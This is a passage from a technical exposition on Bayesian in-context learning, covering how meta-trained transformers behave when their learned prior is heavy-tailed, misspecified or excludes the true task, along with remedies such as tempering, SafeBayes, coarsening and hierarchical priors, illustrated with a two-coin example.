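A density is not a probability, and its value depends on the units of θ, so only the differences between rows are meaningful.

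The theorem gives an upper bound, which can be loose. In the normal example, the prior shifts the posterior mean by 10/(T + 1), so its contribution to the squared error falls roughly as 1/T², faster than the bound's 1/T. The bound shows that heavy-tailed priors have a better guarantee for distant tasks, but it can't prove that light-tailed priors update slowly. The exact calculation does show slow updating for the normal prior.

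### Shifted tasks in trained transformers

Azizian and Hasan tested the prediction by training transformers on tasks from different distributions and then moving the test tasks away from the centre. Their first problem was linear regression with eight coefficients, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a context of 64 examples. For training, they drew the coefficients from Student-t distributions with ν = 3, 5, 10 or infinity (the normal distribution), all with mean 0 and variance 1. Each training step used new tasks. For testing, they drew the coefficients from a normal distribution with its mean shifted by the same amount in every coordinate.

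The transformers trained on lighter-tailed distributions had the lowest error when the shift was small, but those trained on heavier-tailed distributions had lower error when it was large. Changing β in a generalised normal distribution had a much weaker effect on this problem.

The second problem was to predict the next value of an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random motion that keeps returning towards a mean. Each task consisted of an eight-dimensional mean and a speed of return, and the context held 32 values. Heavier tails again gave lower error on large shifts, this time in both families of distributions. They also raised error on unshifted tasks by less than they had in regression.

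These results agree with the theorem's qualitative prediction, but they don't show that slow Bayesian updating caused the errors. Azizian and Hasan call their evidence indirect because they measured prediction error, not the posterior. The regression experiment also gives a specific reason for doubt, because after 64 examples an ideal learner with a normal prior would have removed all but about 1/257 of the shift from its estimate of the coefficients, so even a large shift should barely matter.

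The team used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, as a baseline. With the right penalty, it is exactly the Bayesian predictor for a normal prior. Its error stayed constant as the shift grew, whereas the transformers gained less from longer contexts when the shift was large. Azizian and Hasan attribute the transformers' smaller gains to the low prior probability of the shifted tasks. The baseline result also suggests a more likely explanation, which is that the transformers failed to match the ideal predictor on tasks they had rarely or never seen.

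Heavy tails could reduce that failure too, because they change which tasks the network trains on. Out of a million draws from the Student-t distribution with ν = 3, about 130 lie between 9 and 11. A million draws from N(0, 1) would almost certainly include none, since each has about a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of falling in that range. Li and Teng's bound showed that a network can have a very low average loss and still be badly wrong on tasks this rare.

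Two further tests fit the theory less well. A wider normal distribution also gives distant tasks more density, so by the theorem it should lower error on large shifts. But when the team adjusted the variance of the normal training distribution, only the results on unshifted tasks changed. The team also reweighted the training tasks to make them count roughly equally across the range covered in training. This brought small improvements on large shifts with the Student-t distributions, but practically none with the generalised normal distributions in the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck problem.

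### Heavy tails need many training tasks

Those experiments drew new tasks throughout training. For training that reuses a limited set of N tasks, Azizian and Hasan bound the difference between a network's loss on those tasks and its expected loss on new tasks from the same distribution. The bound shrinks as 1/√N, but it is larger when the distribution has heavier tails.

Let δ be the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, and let q be the order of the highest finite moment of the task distribution. When δ is small, the bound contains the factor δ^(−1/q). For Student-t distributions with whole-number ν, q is ν − 1. If δ is 0.001, the factor is about 2.2 for ν = 10 and 32 for ν = 3. In a small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution, one extreme task can dominate the average. The sample may also contain too few distant tasks to teach the network how to handle other distant tasks.

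The regression experiments showed the same drawback. With few training tasks, the heavier-tailed distributions lost their advantage on shifted tasks, but they regained it as the number of training tasks grew.

The number of training tasks also matters more when observations within a task depend strongly on the past. Azizian and Hasan tested this with stochastic Volterra equations, which describe random processes with long memory. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on unshifted tasks for the processes with the longest memory and barely changed it for those with the shortest.

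Widening the tails therefore helps only if the training run can include enough tasks to fill them. Azizian and Hasan suggest that the same trade-off would apply when language models are trained on a long-tailed mixture of topics and task types, but they tested only numerical problems.

### When a wrong prior does little harm

A prior can be wrong about how often tasks occur without making every episode expensive. Jeon and colleagues prove a bound for a learner that sees M documents of T observations each. A hidden quantity ψ determines how tasks are distributed across the documents, and the learner does exact Bayesian inference but starts from the wrong prior over ψ. Its average extra log loss per observation, compared with a learner that has the right prior, is at most

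D(true prior over ψ ‖ assumed prior over ψ)/(MT).

The proof has two steps. First, the total extra loss is the KL divergence between the two distributions over the whole data set, for the same reason that a network's excess training loss was D(M‖Q). Second, this divergence can't exceed the one between the two priors, because the same process turns ψ into data in both cases, and applying the same process to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. The bound is finite only if the assumed prior gives some probability to everything that is possible under the true prior.

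The division by M depends on carrying information about ψ from one document to the next, which a learner can't do if its weights are frozen and its memory is reset each episode. The proof still works within a single episode. If the tasks in use have distribution μ and the learner's task prior is P, its expected extra loss is at most D(μ‖P) per episode, or D(μ‖P)/T per observation. This bound stays the same however many episodes follow. If μ puts all its weight on one task, D(μ‖P) is log(1/prior) again.

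Suppose users bring the 80% coin in 10% of episodes, but it appeared in only 0.1% of training episodes. The prior understates its frequency a hundredfold, yet D(μ‖P) is just 0.37 nats per episode. If users always bring that coin, D(μ‖P) rises to 6.9 nats. Large errors in the prior therefore add little loss on average as long as the tasks it underrates remain a minority in use.

These bounds assume that the learner computes the Bayesian predictor exactly. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, add the error of a trained network. They study regression problems of varying difficulty and prove that, on tasks from μ,

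excess squared error ≤ 4R √[(χ²(μ, π) + 1) ε] + 2 × (squared error of the ideal predictor on μ).

Excess here is measured relative to a forecaster who knows the true regression function. R bounds the size of that function's values, π is the training distribution over tasks, and ε is how much worse the network does than the ideal predictor on tasks from π. The chi-squared divergence χ²(μ, π) measures how much the task frequencies in use, μ, differ from those in training. Adding 1 to it gives the ratio of a task's frequency in use to its frequency in training, averaged over the tasks in use.

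In the coin example, that average is about 11 if the 80% coin appears in 10% of episodes and 1,000 if it appears in all of them. Taking the square root reduces these to factors of 3.3 and 32. A designer can offset these factors by making ε smaller, and Ma and colleagues prove that ε can be as small as desired if the transformer is large enough and has enough training data.

They also prove that the ideal predictor's error shrinks at the best possible rate for every task in the support of the training distribution. The same network therefore learns easy functions faster than hard ones, without any input indicating which kind it is learning. In their experiment, a transformer trained on functions of varying smoothness had almost the same error with and without a shift in the test distribution. However, the rate describes how the error shrinks as the number of examples grows, so in a context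 of fixed length there may still be a long delay before the error falls.

The strength of the guarantee again depends on the tails of the training distribution. Suppose the tasks in use follow N(5, 1). If the training distribution was N(0, 1), χ² + 1 is e²⁵, or about 72 billion. If it was the Student-t distribution with ν = 3 and variance 1, χ² + 1 is about 334. A network trained on the normal distribution would therefore need an ε about 200 million times smaller to get the same limit on the first term.

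## Confident error when the true task is excluded

All these guarantees require the prior to give some probability to the true task or to tasks near it. If it gives none, log(1/prior) is infinite and the bounds permit any loss. The posterior still updates and can become as concentrated as it would under a correct prior.

Suppose the earlier learner, which trained equally often on an 80% coin and a 20% coin, is given a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. Each head adds 2 bits of evidence for the 80% coin and each tail subtracts 2, so the odds favouring the 80% coin are 4 to the power of heads minus tails. After 55 heads and 45 tails, those odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, even though the flips were close to evenly split.

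The last column below is the expected extra log loss on the next flip, compared with a forecaster who knows the bias is 55%.

| Heads and tails so far | Odds for the 80% coin | Predicted chance of heads | Excess loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 0.005 |
| 11 and 9 | 16 to 1 | 76.5% | 0.111 |
| 22 and 18 | 256 to 1 | 79.8% | 0.155 |
| 55 and 45 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 80.0% | 0.159 |

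A forecaster who ignored the flips and always said 50% would have an excess loss of 0.005 nats per flip. The learner starts with the same prediction, but a single flip raises its expected excess loss to 0.071 nats, and after a hundred flips its excess loss is about 30 times the forecaster's.

Jose, Park and Simeone (2021) show in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning* that, with a correct prior, the excess loss of an ideal Bayesian learner, averaged over tasks from the prior, never rises as observations accumulate. The 55% coin violates their assumption that the model is well specified.

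Learning can still help when the prior excludes the true task. A 75% coin is also missing from the prior, but 80% is a much better prediction for it than 50%. The two predictions do equally well at a bias of about 66%. For any true bias between 34% and 66%, the learner ends up with worse predictions than it started with.

The two coins could also have predicted the 55% coin perfectly between them, because

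7/12 × 0.8 + 5/12 × 0.2 = 0.55.

A posterior that stayed at 7/12 and 5/12 would have no excess loss. But the training loop picks one coin at the start of an episode and keeps it, so under the prior these weights can only represent uncertainty about which coin was picked. Further flips shift the weight onto one coin, and the posterior loses the useful mixture.

Even when the true task is excluded, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of either training coin by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on any sequence, by the same argument used for slow updating. The learner therefore predicts almost as well as the better of its two coins. But over 100 flips with 55 heads, it is still about 16 nats worse than a forecaster who always predicts a 50% chance of heads.

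### Berk's theorem

The drift towards the 80% coin follows from the log odds. If the observations come from P*, the average term that one observation adds to the log odds of task A against task B is

E[log P(x | A)/P(x | B)] = D(P*‖B) − D(P*‖A).

For the 55% coin, the divergence is 0.297 nats to the 20% coin and 0.159 nats to the 80% coin, so the log odds in favor of the 80% coin rise by 0.139 nats per flip on average. If A is the true task, D(P*‖A) is zero and the formula reduces to the one that gave the waiting times for a rare task. If neither task is true, the posterior still concentrates on the closer one. The posterior probability of a task whose divergence exceeds the smallest available by δ shrinks roughly as e^(−δn), however large the smallest divergence is.

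Robert Berk proved the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). He showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the tasks in the prior's support with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, a set he called the asymptotic carrier. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), he gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, and found that exponential models, which include coins and normal distributions, behave well under mild assumptions.

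Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters, such as unknown curves and densities. Apart from a technical condition on likelihood ratios, their theorem requires the following:

- At least one task in the support has a finite KL divergence from the truth. A coin that can land on its edge fails this condition if no training coin could.
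- The prior gives enough probability to tasks that fit almost as well as the closest one.
- The set of tasks is not too complex. A limited number of groups must cover the tasks far from the closest one, and the data must be able to tell each group apart from it.

The theorem also assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, which rules out data that depend on the learner's own actions.

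The closest task can be right about what matters to the user. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, a model for estimating an unknown curve by regression wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed, but the posterior still finds the correct curve. In the 55% coin example, however, the closest task is wrong about the number that the learner has to predict.

### When two tasks are equally close

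If the real coin is fair, both training coins have a divergence of 0.223 nats from it, so the log odds follow a random walk with no drift and steps of ±1.39 nats. The walk's typical size grows with the square root of the number of flips. After 100 flips it is about 14 nats, which again means odds of a million to one. In 37% of runs the odds are at least that extreme, and in 76% one of the two coins has a posterior probability above 99%.

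The learner's first prediction, 50%, is exactly right, but its posterior then keeps switching between near-certainty in the 80% coin and near-certainty in the 20% coin, because a symmetric random walk returns to zero infinitely often. The reversals become rarer as the walk spreads out, so someone watching a single run could easily mistake a long stretch on one side for a settled conclusion.

Berk gave an example of this kind of failure, in which the posterior stays on the set of closest tasks but never converges to any distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart describe a normal model that allows any mean of at most −1 or at least 1. When the true mean is 0, the distributions with means −1 and 1 are tied for closest. They consider such ties somewhat artificial, and prove that a closest task is unique if the set of tasks contains every mixture of its members, which a set of two coins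 does not.

Long-lasting swings don't require an exact tie. If the real coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, the 80% coin is slightly closer, and the evidence will eventually favor it. But the average drift takes about 250,000 flips to match the typical random wandering.

Even with the 55% coin, the posterior can be misleading for a while. After 100 flips, about 13% of runs have more tails than heads, and in those runs the posterior favours the 20% coin.

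### How normalisation hides a bad fit

The posterior does not show that both coins fit badly, because the data affect it only through the tasks' relative fit. Bayes's rule multiplies each task's prior by its likelihood and divides by M(x), the sum of these products. If the data become a billion times less probable under every task, the products and M(x) all shrink by the same factor, and the posterior stays the same.

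With the two coins, ten heads in a row produce odds of 4¹⁰ for the 80% coin, and so do 55 heads and 45 tails. The 80% coin has an 11% chance of landing heads ten times in a row, but only about a 1 in 70 million chance of landing heads at most 55 times in 100 flips. An ideal learner still has the same posterior in both cases and makes the same predictions from then on.

The missing information is in M(x), which Evans and Moshonov use to check for prior-data conflict but which is not retained in the posterior. It also shows up in the log losses. A learner certain of the 80% coin would lose an average of 0.50 nats per flip if that coin were in use, but it loses 0.85 with the 55% coin. Anyone recording the losses would clearly see the difference after 100 flips, but computing the posterior does not involve comparing the losses with their expected value.

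Measures of uncertainty that rely on the posterior also give no warning when the true task is excluded. Jose and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data could remove, as the mutual information between the next observation and the unknown task, given the data so far. If the model is correct, this equals the expected excess loss. For the two-coin learner, it starts at 0.193 nats and falls below a millionth of a nat after 55 heads and 45 tails, while the actual excess loss rises from 0.005 to 0.159 nats.

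### Credible sets with the wrong width

When tasks vary continuously, a posterior is usually reported as a credible set, such as an interval that contains 95% of its probability. If the model is correct and smooth and there are enough data, the interval also covers the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that this coverage can fail when the model is misspecified. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution centered on a good estimate of the closest task, but its width can be wrong.

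Their example is a learner that assumes normal noise with variance 1 when the real variance is σ². The closest task in the learner's prior has the correct mean, so its estimate converges to the true mean. After n observations, its 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, but an interval with correct coverage would extend 1.96σ/√n. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 3, the learner's interval covers the true mean only 49% of the time, and with a standard deviation of 10 this falls to 16%. If the noise is weaker than the learner assumes, the interval is too wide. Depending on σ, coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and more data don't help, because both widths shrink at the same rate. Measurements have also found this kind of overconfidence in neural networks trained to output posteriors.

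Even the correct width would describe uncertainty only about the closest task, which may not be what the user wants to know. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a decision-maker should act on the closest value, which economists call pseudo-true. To set aside sampling error, they assume that the distribution of the data is known exactly. For a class of priors over both the quantity of interest and the size of the model's error, they find that the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value only if the prior treats the error as negligible. Small changes to such a prior can destroy this concentration.

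Andrews and colleagues propose a different interval, with a width proportional to how badly the best parameter value fits. The width therefore depends on absolute fit, which normalisation removes. The interval covers the true value at the stated rate, on average, under every prior in their class, however wrong the model is. It works only when the model has more testable restrictions than parameters, because otherwise some parameter value fits perfectly and there is no misfit to measure.

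### A regression that never settles

In the cases so far, the posterior has either found the task closest to the true one or moved between tasks tied for closest. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports simulations in which it does neither.

In their simplest data set, a fair coin toss determines how each point is generated. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is normal noise around zero, while on tails the point is exactly (0, 0). The model is a polynomial in x of unknown degree plus normal noise with the same variance everywhere. It is wrong only about the noise, which is absent from half the points. The closest task in the model is the horizontal line y = 0 with half the noise variance of the noisy points. This task also has the true curve, gives the lowest squared error and has substantial prior probability.

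Standard Bayesian updating nevertheless moves away from the line. As the sample grows, the posterior puts more weight on polynomials of higher and higher degree, and their predictions have a large squared error. In a variant with one model of fixed, high dimension, the posterior eventually converges to the line, but this takes far more data than it would if the model were correct.

Standard updating works very well when Grünwald and van Ommen fit the model without the points at the origin, even though those points lie exactly on the right line. The trouble seems to come from averaging. Each polynomial in the model has the same noise everywhere, but averaging polynomials that agree at x = 0 and differ elsewhere gives a prediction that is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This is closer to the true pattern of noise than any single polynomial can get.

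The averaged prediction can therefore have a lower log loss than the closest task, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. They conclude that standard Bayes is fine if only log loss matters, but that it harms squared error and the model's estimate of its own accuracy. Meta-training on log loss would reward a network for imitating this behaviour, even if its user wanted only the curve.

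The simulations show that a misspecified posterior doesn't always concentrate near the closest task, contrary to common belief. This is consistent with Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem, because the model doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It is unclear how often real data cause the same problem, and Grünwald and van Ommen say this needs further study. Their result held when they varied the priors and when they moved the easy points slightly away from the origin.

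### Tempering the likelihood

Statisticians have proposed several changes to Bayes's rule that make it less confident when the model is wrong. A meta-trained network won't learn any of them by itself, because ordinary updating gives the lowest loss on the training distribution. A designer would have to build one into the training or apply it to an explicit posterior.

The simplest change is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

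tempered posterior ∝ P(τ) P(x | τ)^η.

At η = 1 this is Bayes's rule, and at η = 0 the posterior never moves from the prior. In between, each observation counts as a fraction η of an observation. For the two-coin learner, the odds after h heads and t tails become 4^(η(h − t)). If exactly 55% of the flips are heads, the results are:

| η | Odds after 100 flips | Excess loss, in nats | Odds after 1,000 flips | Excess loss, in nats |
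|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.159 | about 10⁶⁰ to 1 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.158 | about 10³⁰ to 1 | 0.159 |
| 0.1 | 4 to 1 | 0.037 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.159 |

Tempering delays the error without removing it. With η = 0.1, the learner reaches the same false certainty after ten times as many flips. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, make the same point for any finite set of candidate distributions with a unique closest member. Multiplying the log odds by a constant doesn't change which task the learner ends up favoring. With a fair coin, the swings in the log odds are smaller but still grow with the square root of the number of flips.

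Updating with η = 0.1 is slower when the prior is right. If the 80% coin is in use, the log odds take about 55 flips on average to reach 99% certainty, compared with about 6 under ordinary updating.

In the regression problem, tempering works much better because the support contains a good task that had received too little posterior weight. But η is hard to choose. Grünwald and van Ommen found that the usual Bayesian method, which picks the η with the best record of predictions, chooses a value close to 1 and does not improve the results, because that record measures the averaged prediction, which was misleadingly good.

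Their algorithm, SafeBayes, changes the score. For each candidate η, it goes through the data in order. At each step, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points and records the average log loss that a single task drawn at random from this posterior would have on the next point. It selects the η with the lowest total loss. Polynomials that each predict badly therefore no longer score well just because their combined prediction is good. In the polynomial example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across the experiments, it was hardly worse than standard updating when the model was correct.

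SafeBayes wouldn't help the two-coin learner, because it helps to find a single good task and the two-coin prior doesn't contain one. On the 55% coin, predicting from the 80% coin alone has an expected loss of 0.85 nats per flip, compared with 0.99 for the 20% coin alone. The expected score is therefore lowest when the posterior moves to the 80% coin as fast as possible, which means η = 1. The ordinary Bayesian score fails on the problem where SafeBayes succeeds, but it would choose a small η here because, unlike SafeBayes, it gives credit to the average of the two coins.

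### Limiting how much the data can count

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, start from the idea that the observations may be a slightly corrupted version of data the model could have produced. Ordinary updating conditions on the model producing exactly the observed data. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the model producing data whose distribution is close to the observed one, where the allowed KL divergence is itself random with mean 1/α. To a good approximation, this is a tempered posterior with exponent α/(α + n), so n observations count as

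αn/(α + n)

observations. This number never exceeds α, and the posterior never becomes completely concentrated.

Their demonstration compares the hypothesis that a coin is fair with the alternative that its bias could be anything. They set α to 1,250 to tolerate shifts of about 2 percentage points. Suppose corrupted data from a fair coin show 51% heads. After 100,000 flips, the standard posterior gives the fair coin a probability of about one in two million, while the coarsened posterior still gives it 96%. If the data show 56% heads, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior probability that the coin is fair falls to about 0.3%.

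For the two-coin learner, α = 1,250 would be far too large, since the log odds could still reach 173 nats. A designer who knew that the real coin might be as far from the nearest training coin as the 55% coin is would set α to about 6.3 (1/α = 0.159). The odds for the 80% coin then level off at 2.4 to 1, and the prediction levels off at 62%. This removes most of the excess loss, leaving 0.011 nats, although always predicting 50% would still be slightly better. With a fair coin, the log odds tend to zero and the swings die out, which would not happen with a fixed exponent.

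The drawback is that the learner also has to ignore good evidence. This matters little with two very different coins, because a few flips are enough to distinguish them. It matters much more for a learner trained on coins of every bias. With α = 6.3 and a 70% coin, that learner's prediction would level off at 65%, with a posterior standard deviation of 16 percentage points, however many flips it saw. Miller and Dunson call this lack of concentration the method's main disadvantage. *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023), which applies the method to models of several interacting time series, likewise warns that credible sets become too large if the model is approximately correct. The right α depends on how wrong the model is, which the designer doesn't know in advance for an excluded task that nobody anticipated.

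### Rules that learn a mixture

Bervoets, Faure and Renou study a rule that can keep the useful mixture of the two coins. After each observation, the new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the Bayesian update:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update.

The weight γ shrinks over time, for example as 1/n, but slowly enough that learning never stops. Psychologists introduced the rule in the 1960s to describe people who underreact to evidence. Bervoets and colleagues prove that when the sets of candidates and outcomes are finite, the rule's predictions converge to the mixture of candidates closest to the truth, whereas predictions from Bayes's rule converge to the single closest candidate.

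To see why, let q be the probability of the 80% coin, so that the predicted chance of heads is p = 0.2 + 0.6q. On the 55% coin, the average change that a Bayesian update makes to q is

q × [0.55 × 0.8/p + 0.45 × 0.2/(1 − p) − 1].

At p = 0.55 the bracket is 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0, so q doesn't tend to move. If p is lower, q tends to rise, and if p is higher, q tends to fall. The balance point is q = 7/12.

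Ordinary updating has the same balance point, but q can't stay there. From q = 58%, one head moves q to 85% and one tail moves it to 26%. With γ = 0.01, a head moves it only to 58.6%. These small steps average out the randomness of the flips, so q settles where the mixture predicts best.

When the model is correct and no two candidates are identical, the belief settles on a single candidate. A belief that stays at 7/12 is therefore evidence that neither coin is the real one. Bervoets and colleagues suggest turning this into a formal test.

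The rule also has drawbacks. If the 80% coin is in use, the belief converges to that coin, but very slowly. With γ = 1/n, the 20% coin would typically still have a probability of several percent after 1,000 flips, while ordinary updating typically takes it below one in ten million within 20 flips. If γ is constant, the belief need not converge at all. In one of their simulations, it keeps oscillating around the best mixture.

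A rule that predicts better can also be worse at identifying the true state of the world. In another of their examples, a signal appears two thirds of the time in the true state, but the model gives it a probability of 90% in the true state and 10% in the other. Ordinary updating still identifies the true state, while the conservative rule settles at a probability of 17/24 for it. If the model's two percentages are swapped, ordinary updating ends up with all the probability on the false state, while the conservative rule leaves 7/24 on the true one.

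The mixtures that this rule learns are fixed, so they can't capture a pattern over time, such as strictly alternating heads and tails.

Ordinary updating can also find a good enough mixture if the prior includes it. Bervoets and colleagues note that their rule learns the same thing as a Bayesian whose prior covers all mixtures of the original candidates. For the two coins, training on every bias between 20% and 80% would give such a prior. It would include the 55% coin, and the excess loss per flip would tend to zero, but the designer has to widen the training distribution before the weights are frozen.

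## Why updating cannot revise the prior

The two-coin learner can't widen its prior during an episode, even after thousands of flips that neither coin explains. The argument for this has four premises.

1. The weights are frozen, so within an episode only the learner's memory of the observations changes.
2. Bayes's rule uses the observations only to reweight tasks that are already in the prior.
3. A task with zero weight keeps zero weight, because zero times any likelihood is zero.
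4. The update depends only on how well the tasks fit relative to one another, so nothing in it responds when they all fit badly.

Any change to the set of tasks, or to their probabilities at the start of an episode, must therefore come from outside the update.

M assigns a probability to every possible sequence before the first flip, and each later prediction is the ratio of two of these probabilities. The two-coin learner's prediction of 80% after 55 heads and 45 tails was therefore fixed before anyone flipped the coin. In one sense, the learner revises its prior with every flip, since the posterior after ten flips serves as the prior for the eleventh, but this doesn't change M. When the learner's memory is reset, the next episode starts from the same M.

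The last three premises describe an ideal learner. A trained network whose predictions differ from M's could violate them, with better or worse results. The first premise excludes systems that keep training while in use. Bandit agents that re-estimate their prior between tasks do so with a separate procedure. However, several techniques seem to give a learner with frozen weights a new prior.

### Installing a prior through the prompt

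A user who can't change the weights can still choose what comes first in the context. Because the posterior after a prompt acts as the prior for whatever follows, a well-chosen prompt might replace an unsuitable prior.

Genewein and colleagues tested this on an LSTM and a transformer that they had trained on coins of every bias. They adapted the networks to two targets: a single 20% coin, and a mixture in which each sequence came from a 20% coin or an 80% coin with equal probability. A network that adapted perfectly to the mixture would behave like the two-coin learner.

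For each target, the team compared prompts with changes to the weights. The prompts were either six ordinary flips chosen by exhaustive search or six vectors tuned by gradient descent. The weight changes ranged from retraining the whole network to LoRA, which learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. They tuned on sequences of 50 flips and tested on sequences of up to 200.

As we saw, tuned vectors produced optimal predictions for the single coin where a prompt of six flips could not. A longer prompt of ordinary flips would work for an ideal learner, because each new flip would then change its prediction less. After one head and five tails, Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of heads, and another head raises this to 33%. After 200 heads and 800 tails, it gives 20.06%, and another head adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

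No prompt gave optimal predictions for the mixture, even with 25 vectors instead of six, but retraining all the weights or using LoRA on the transformer did. The Bayesian account explains why a prefix of ordinary flips fails. Under a uniform prior, the posterior has a single peak, at the share of heads so far. The two-coin learner needs a prior with two peaks, at 20% and 80%, and nothing in between. Over 50 flips from the mixture, a learner with a uniform prior has an expected excess loss of about 1.5 nats, compared with 0.7 for the two-coin learner. An ordinary prefix makes the uniform learner slightly worse on average, because it concentrates the posterior around one bias.

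Genewein and colleagues derive two general limits from this reasoning. A prompt usually can't make an ideal learner behave as if its prior were a mixture of several tasks, because the posterior tends to narrow to one. A prompt also can't make the learner perform a task substantially unlike everything in the training mixture.

The first limit has exceptions. A learner whose prior already consists of two coins keeps both after equal numbers of heads and tails. An unusual prompt can even make a learner less certain. Suppose 99% of training coins were fair and 1% always landed tails. After seven tails in a row, the learner gives the always-tails coin a probability of 56%. It was nearly certain that the coin was fair and is now unsure, but it still considers only the two kinds of coin it trained on.

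Tuned vectors are not observations, so these limits don't strictly apply to them. The team found that tuned vectors could make even an untrained transformer predict flips of coins of every bias almost as well as Laplace's rule, although its predictions deteriorated soon after the 50 flips used for tuning. That network had learned no prior to update, so the vectors must have worked by changing its activations directly. So although the prompts the team tried failed on the mixture, another prompt might succeed.

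Even a successful prompt of this kind would revise the prior from outside. Tuning the vectors took 1,000 steps of gradient descent on 256,000 sequences from the target distribution. Someone had to know what the new tasks were, collect data from them and run an optimizer.

### Learning the prior from example data sets

A designer can instead train the learner to infer its prior from examples. Suppose each training episode begins by drawing a mint at random. At half of the mints, 90% of the coins are 80% coins and 10% are 20% coins, while at the other half the proportions are reversed. Before the learner predicts a new coin, it sees enough flips from 20 other coins of the same mint to identify each of them. If 18 are 80% coins, the odds that the mint is of the first kind are 9¹⁶ to 1, and the learner gives the new coin a 90% chance of being an 80% coin, compared with 50% without the examples.

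Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, apply this idea to regression. Each episode draws the parameters of a prior and samples 21 tasks from it, each with its own eight regression coefficients. A small transformer receives 50 data points from each of 20 tasks as a prefix and has to make predictions for the 21st task. In the basic experiments, the prior is a normal distribution with variance 1 and the same mean for every coefficient. The training loop draws this mean uniformly between −8 and 8.

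Zhu and colleagues compared the transformer with hierarchical Bayesian inference, given the same data and the same distribution over priors. They computed the hierarchical predictions with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow sampling method that approximates exact inference. For linear regression with means inside the training range, the transformer's predictions were almost identical to these.

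They also checked that the transformer used the prefix as information about the prior, rather than pooling all the data points as if they came from the target task. Its predictions were much closer to those of correct Bayesian inference than to those of a method that pooled the data.

The next table shows results for logistic regression, where the outcome is yes or no, after 20 observations of the target task. Each entry is the KL divergence, in thousandths, from a predictor that knows the true prior, so lower is better. Outcomes are more predictable when the mean is larger, so the useful comparison is within each column.

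| Method | Mean 0 | Mean 8 | Mean 10, outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical MCMC | 2.2 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Transformer with example data sets | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Transformer without them | 12.6 | 37.0 | 62.7 |

The examples help most when the prior is far from the centre. At a mean of 10, the transformer does better than the hierarchical method, which assigns zero probability to means above 8. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the network can extrapolate to new priors. This is a small departure from ideal updating that happens to be useful, at a mean only slightly outside the range.

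Their experiments with heavy-tailed priors show where such extrapolation stops. They drew the coefficients from Student-t distributions with varying degrees of freedom ν. A transformer trained only at log ν = 3, where the tails are fairly light, still predicted well at log ν = 1. It failed from log ν = 0 downwards, where the distribution has neither a mean nor a variance. Transformers needed heavier tails in their training mixture to predict well there, and those trained down to log ν = −2 or −3 were close to optimal throughout. Hierarchical MCMC succeeded and failed in almost exactly the same cases, which suggests that the limit came mostly from the assumed range of priors and not from a defect in the network.

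More evidence about the prior can also make the network worse. In another test, a transformer was trained on inputs with at most ten example data sets. Its divergence was about 0.001 when it was given ten and about 0.03 when it was given 20, while hierarchical MCMC did not get worse. Zhu and colleagues think the main cause is that the input was much longer than any in training.

The clearest failure came with real data. The task was to predict air temperatures in Central Europe from ERA5, a climate data set, and the prefix held two data sets from the same area at other times. When the training data covered all of 2019, the prefix lowered the log loss on new data from −2.02 to −2.33 and helped about as much on data from 2020. (Log loss can be negative for continuous outcomes because it uses probability densities.) The team then trained on the first half of the year, chose among training runs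 using the last two weeks of June, and tested on the second half.

| Example data sets | Log loss, late June | Log loss, July to December | Squared error, July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.28 | −0.39 | 0.007 |
| Two | −2.06 | 7.13 | 1.254 |

The prefix helped in June but badly hurt performance afterwards, probably because the relationships between data sets the network had learned no longer held. The size of the failure depends partly on how the team chose the network, since the training settings that did best in June were nearly the worst later in the year. A version of the network that ignored the order of the example data sets did much better, with a loss of −0.20, but it also did better without the prefix, with a loss of −0.58.

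In all these experiments, the learner can revise its prior for one task because it has a fixed prior over priors. The training loop draws λ, the parameters of a prior, from a distribution p(λ), and the weights fix that distribution just as they fixed the original prior. In effect, the 21 data sets form one long episode, and λ is the task that the learner infers.

The same errors can therefore recur one level up. Suppose the real mint makes equal numbers of the two coins, which no training mint did. If the 20 examples include 11 of the 80% coins and 9 of the others, the odds for the first kind of mint are 81 to 1, and the learner gives the next coin an 89% chance of being an 80% coin, when the correct figure is 50%. A designer could add mints of every kind, and then a distribution over distributions of mints. Each added level makes the fixed assumption less restrictive, but updating can never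 revise the highest level.

### A prior over all programs

Perhaps the designer could end this regress with a prior that leaves nothing out. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over all computer programs. Feed random bits to a universal computer, one that can run any program, and record what it prints. The probability that the output starts with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

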